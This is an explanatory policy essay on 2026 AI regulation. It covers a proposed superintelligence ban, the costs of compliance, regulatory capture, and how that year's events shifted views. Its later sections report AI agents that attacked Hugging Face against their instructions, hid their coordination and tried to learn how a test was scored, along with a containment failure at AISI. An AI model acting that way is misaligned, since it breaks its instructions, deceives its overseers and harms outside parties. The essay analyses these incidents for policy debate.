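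On September 3, 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says the bill would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligent AI and direct the United States to seek international agreements to do the same. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had safety rules in place. The OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

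The argument for a ban depends on the harm being irreversible. If humanity permanently lost control of an AI system, evidence that a ban had been necessary would come too late to act on, so waiting for it would have no value. Supporters also don't have to believe that disaster is likely, only that the chance is too high for a loss of that size.

The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a serious problem. It covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Current models arguably meet that test already, an objection the libertarian magazine Reason raised in November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The article also reported that Casar was giving priority to a narrower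 ban on AI that builds better AI. The bill's second test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the actual fear but much harder to measure.

Winter and Bullock doubt that a halt in democracies would reduce the long-term danger, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within one country, but thinks that structural features of AI development weaken traditional regulation at the global frontier.

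Supporters of a pause respond that this is a reason for an international agreement. Felix Choussat argued in AI Frontiers that preventing cheating would not require futuristic technology, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Such access may be technically possible, but it would expose each country's most valuable secrets to its main rival, and neither government has agreed to it.

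### What rules cost, and who can afford them

Independent evidence on the cost of frontier rules is scarce, partly because most of the rules are new. Winter and Bullock say Biden's proposed reporting requirement would have amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. The Commerce Department's higher estimate is more believable, because staff would have had to gather the answers, but even that cost would have been trivial for a frontier developer. Winter and Bullock also report that none of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea in their comments on the rule.

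A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that a company without a quality management system for high-risk AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These sums could hurt a start-up that makes hiring software but would be negligible for a frontier developer. They are also forecasts and exclude the cost of delayed or cancelled products, which critics of regulation worry about most.

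Thierer argues that complicated rules help large companies because "paperwork favors the powerful". The arithmetic supports him when every company has the same duty. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $20 billion, a 40-fold difference.

Research on the EU's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, found effects of this kind. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% soon after the law took effect, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. These changes had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law and that new releases fell by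 half.

The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, while the main duties under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The two AI laws are therefore unlikely to seriously harm start-ups directly. The companies most at risk are those just above a threshold and those that depend on larger developers for models.

Large developers might welcome regulation that keeps competitors out. Chilson and Thierer's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* (2026) quotes David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A company's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims, but it does not show that they are false. The same applies to investors who oppose the rules. The design of a rule is better evidence of whom it favours. A public reporting duty that exempts small companies gives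 large developers little protection from competition, but a licence with secret criteria could give them a lot.

### Did the events of 2026 change anyone's mind?

OpenAI changed its position most clearly. It opposed SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face. Most other participants changed their positions less, or moved further in the direction they already favoured. Sanders used the attack to support a ban on superintelligent AI, but he had proposed to halt data centres months earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that support for the new bill was unclear.

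OpenAI's announcement of the attack did not sway Bolt (2026). Three weeks later, in *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem*, he complained that governments were still regulating based on predictions, and wanted practical effects to guide policy.

The government's behaviour seems to have influenced free-market writers more than the models' behaviour did. Neil Chilson and Thierer responded to the export-control order against Anthropic by asking Congress for a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety" under civilian control. Thierer had accepted light federal rules the year before, so the change was mainly in urgency. In November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) also supported light regulation that "addresses core concerns". Londoño expected the new Congress to want much heavier rules and the president to veto them.

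Some members of the public were alarmed. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes neighbours in New Jersey asking their representative about machines that improve themselves and take over the world. One meeting can't show how common this alarm was, and Barrett suspects that technology executives use apocalyptic talk as a distraction.

The events justify a much larger change of view about cyberattacks than about loss of control. Before July, it was reasonable to doubt that AI agents would break into a real company without human direction. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they would, and other developers then found similar cases. AISI's tests showed that the newest models could also defeat a much better defended network from a foothold inside it. Cyber risk now meets Thierer's own standard of a concrete, near-term threat. It is still uncertain how much damage criminals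 will do with such models when they face safeguards and human defenders.

The evidence on biological weapons changed less. Barrett mentions a September report by Anthropic about criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. The report shows that some people want such help, which matters because sceptics had questioned whether anyone would try, but it does not show that a model enabled someone to build a working weapon.

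The July attack showed that some of the behaviour behind concerns about loss of control can occur outside the laboratory. The agents knowingly broke their instructions and tried to hide their coordination. LawAI reports that even AISI had announced a serious containment failure of its own. But the agents in the July attack were mostly trying to learn how a test was scored, and people regained control once they noticed, so the incident fell well short of a system that nobody can stop.

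How far this should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising the attack would be if the danger were small. Suppose a person thought there was a 10% chance that control of AI would become a catastrophic problem. Suppose also that an incident like July's was 90% likely if it would and 60% likely if it would not, since careless testing could cause one either way. The odds then rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5:

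(1 ÷ 9) × 1.5 ≈ 0.17, or a probability of about 14%

Someone who had thought such an incident almost impossible in a controllable system should change their view much more. The attack is stronger evidence about the developers than about the distant future of the technology, because it showed that a leading company could miss its agents' misconduct for days even though it had the records that would have revealed it.
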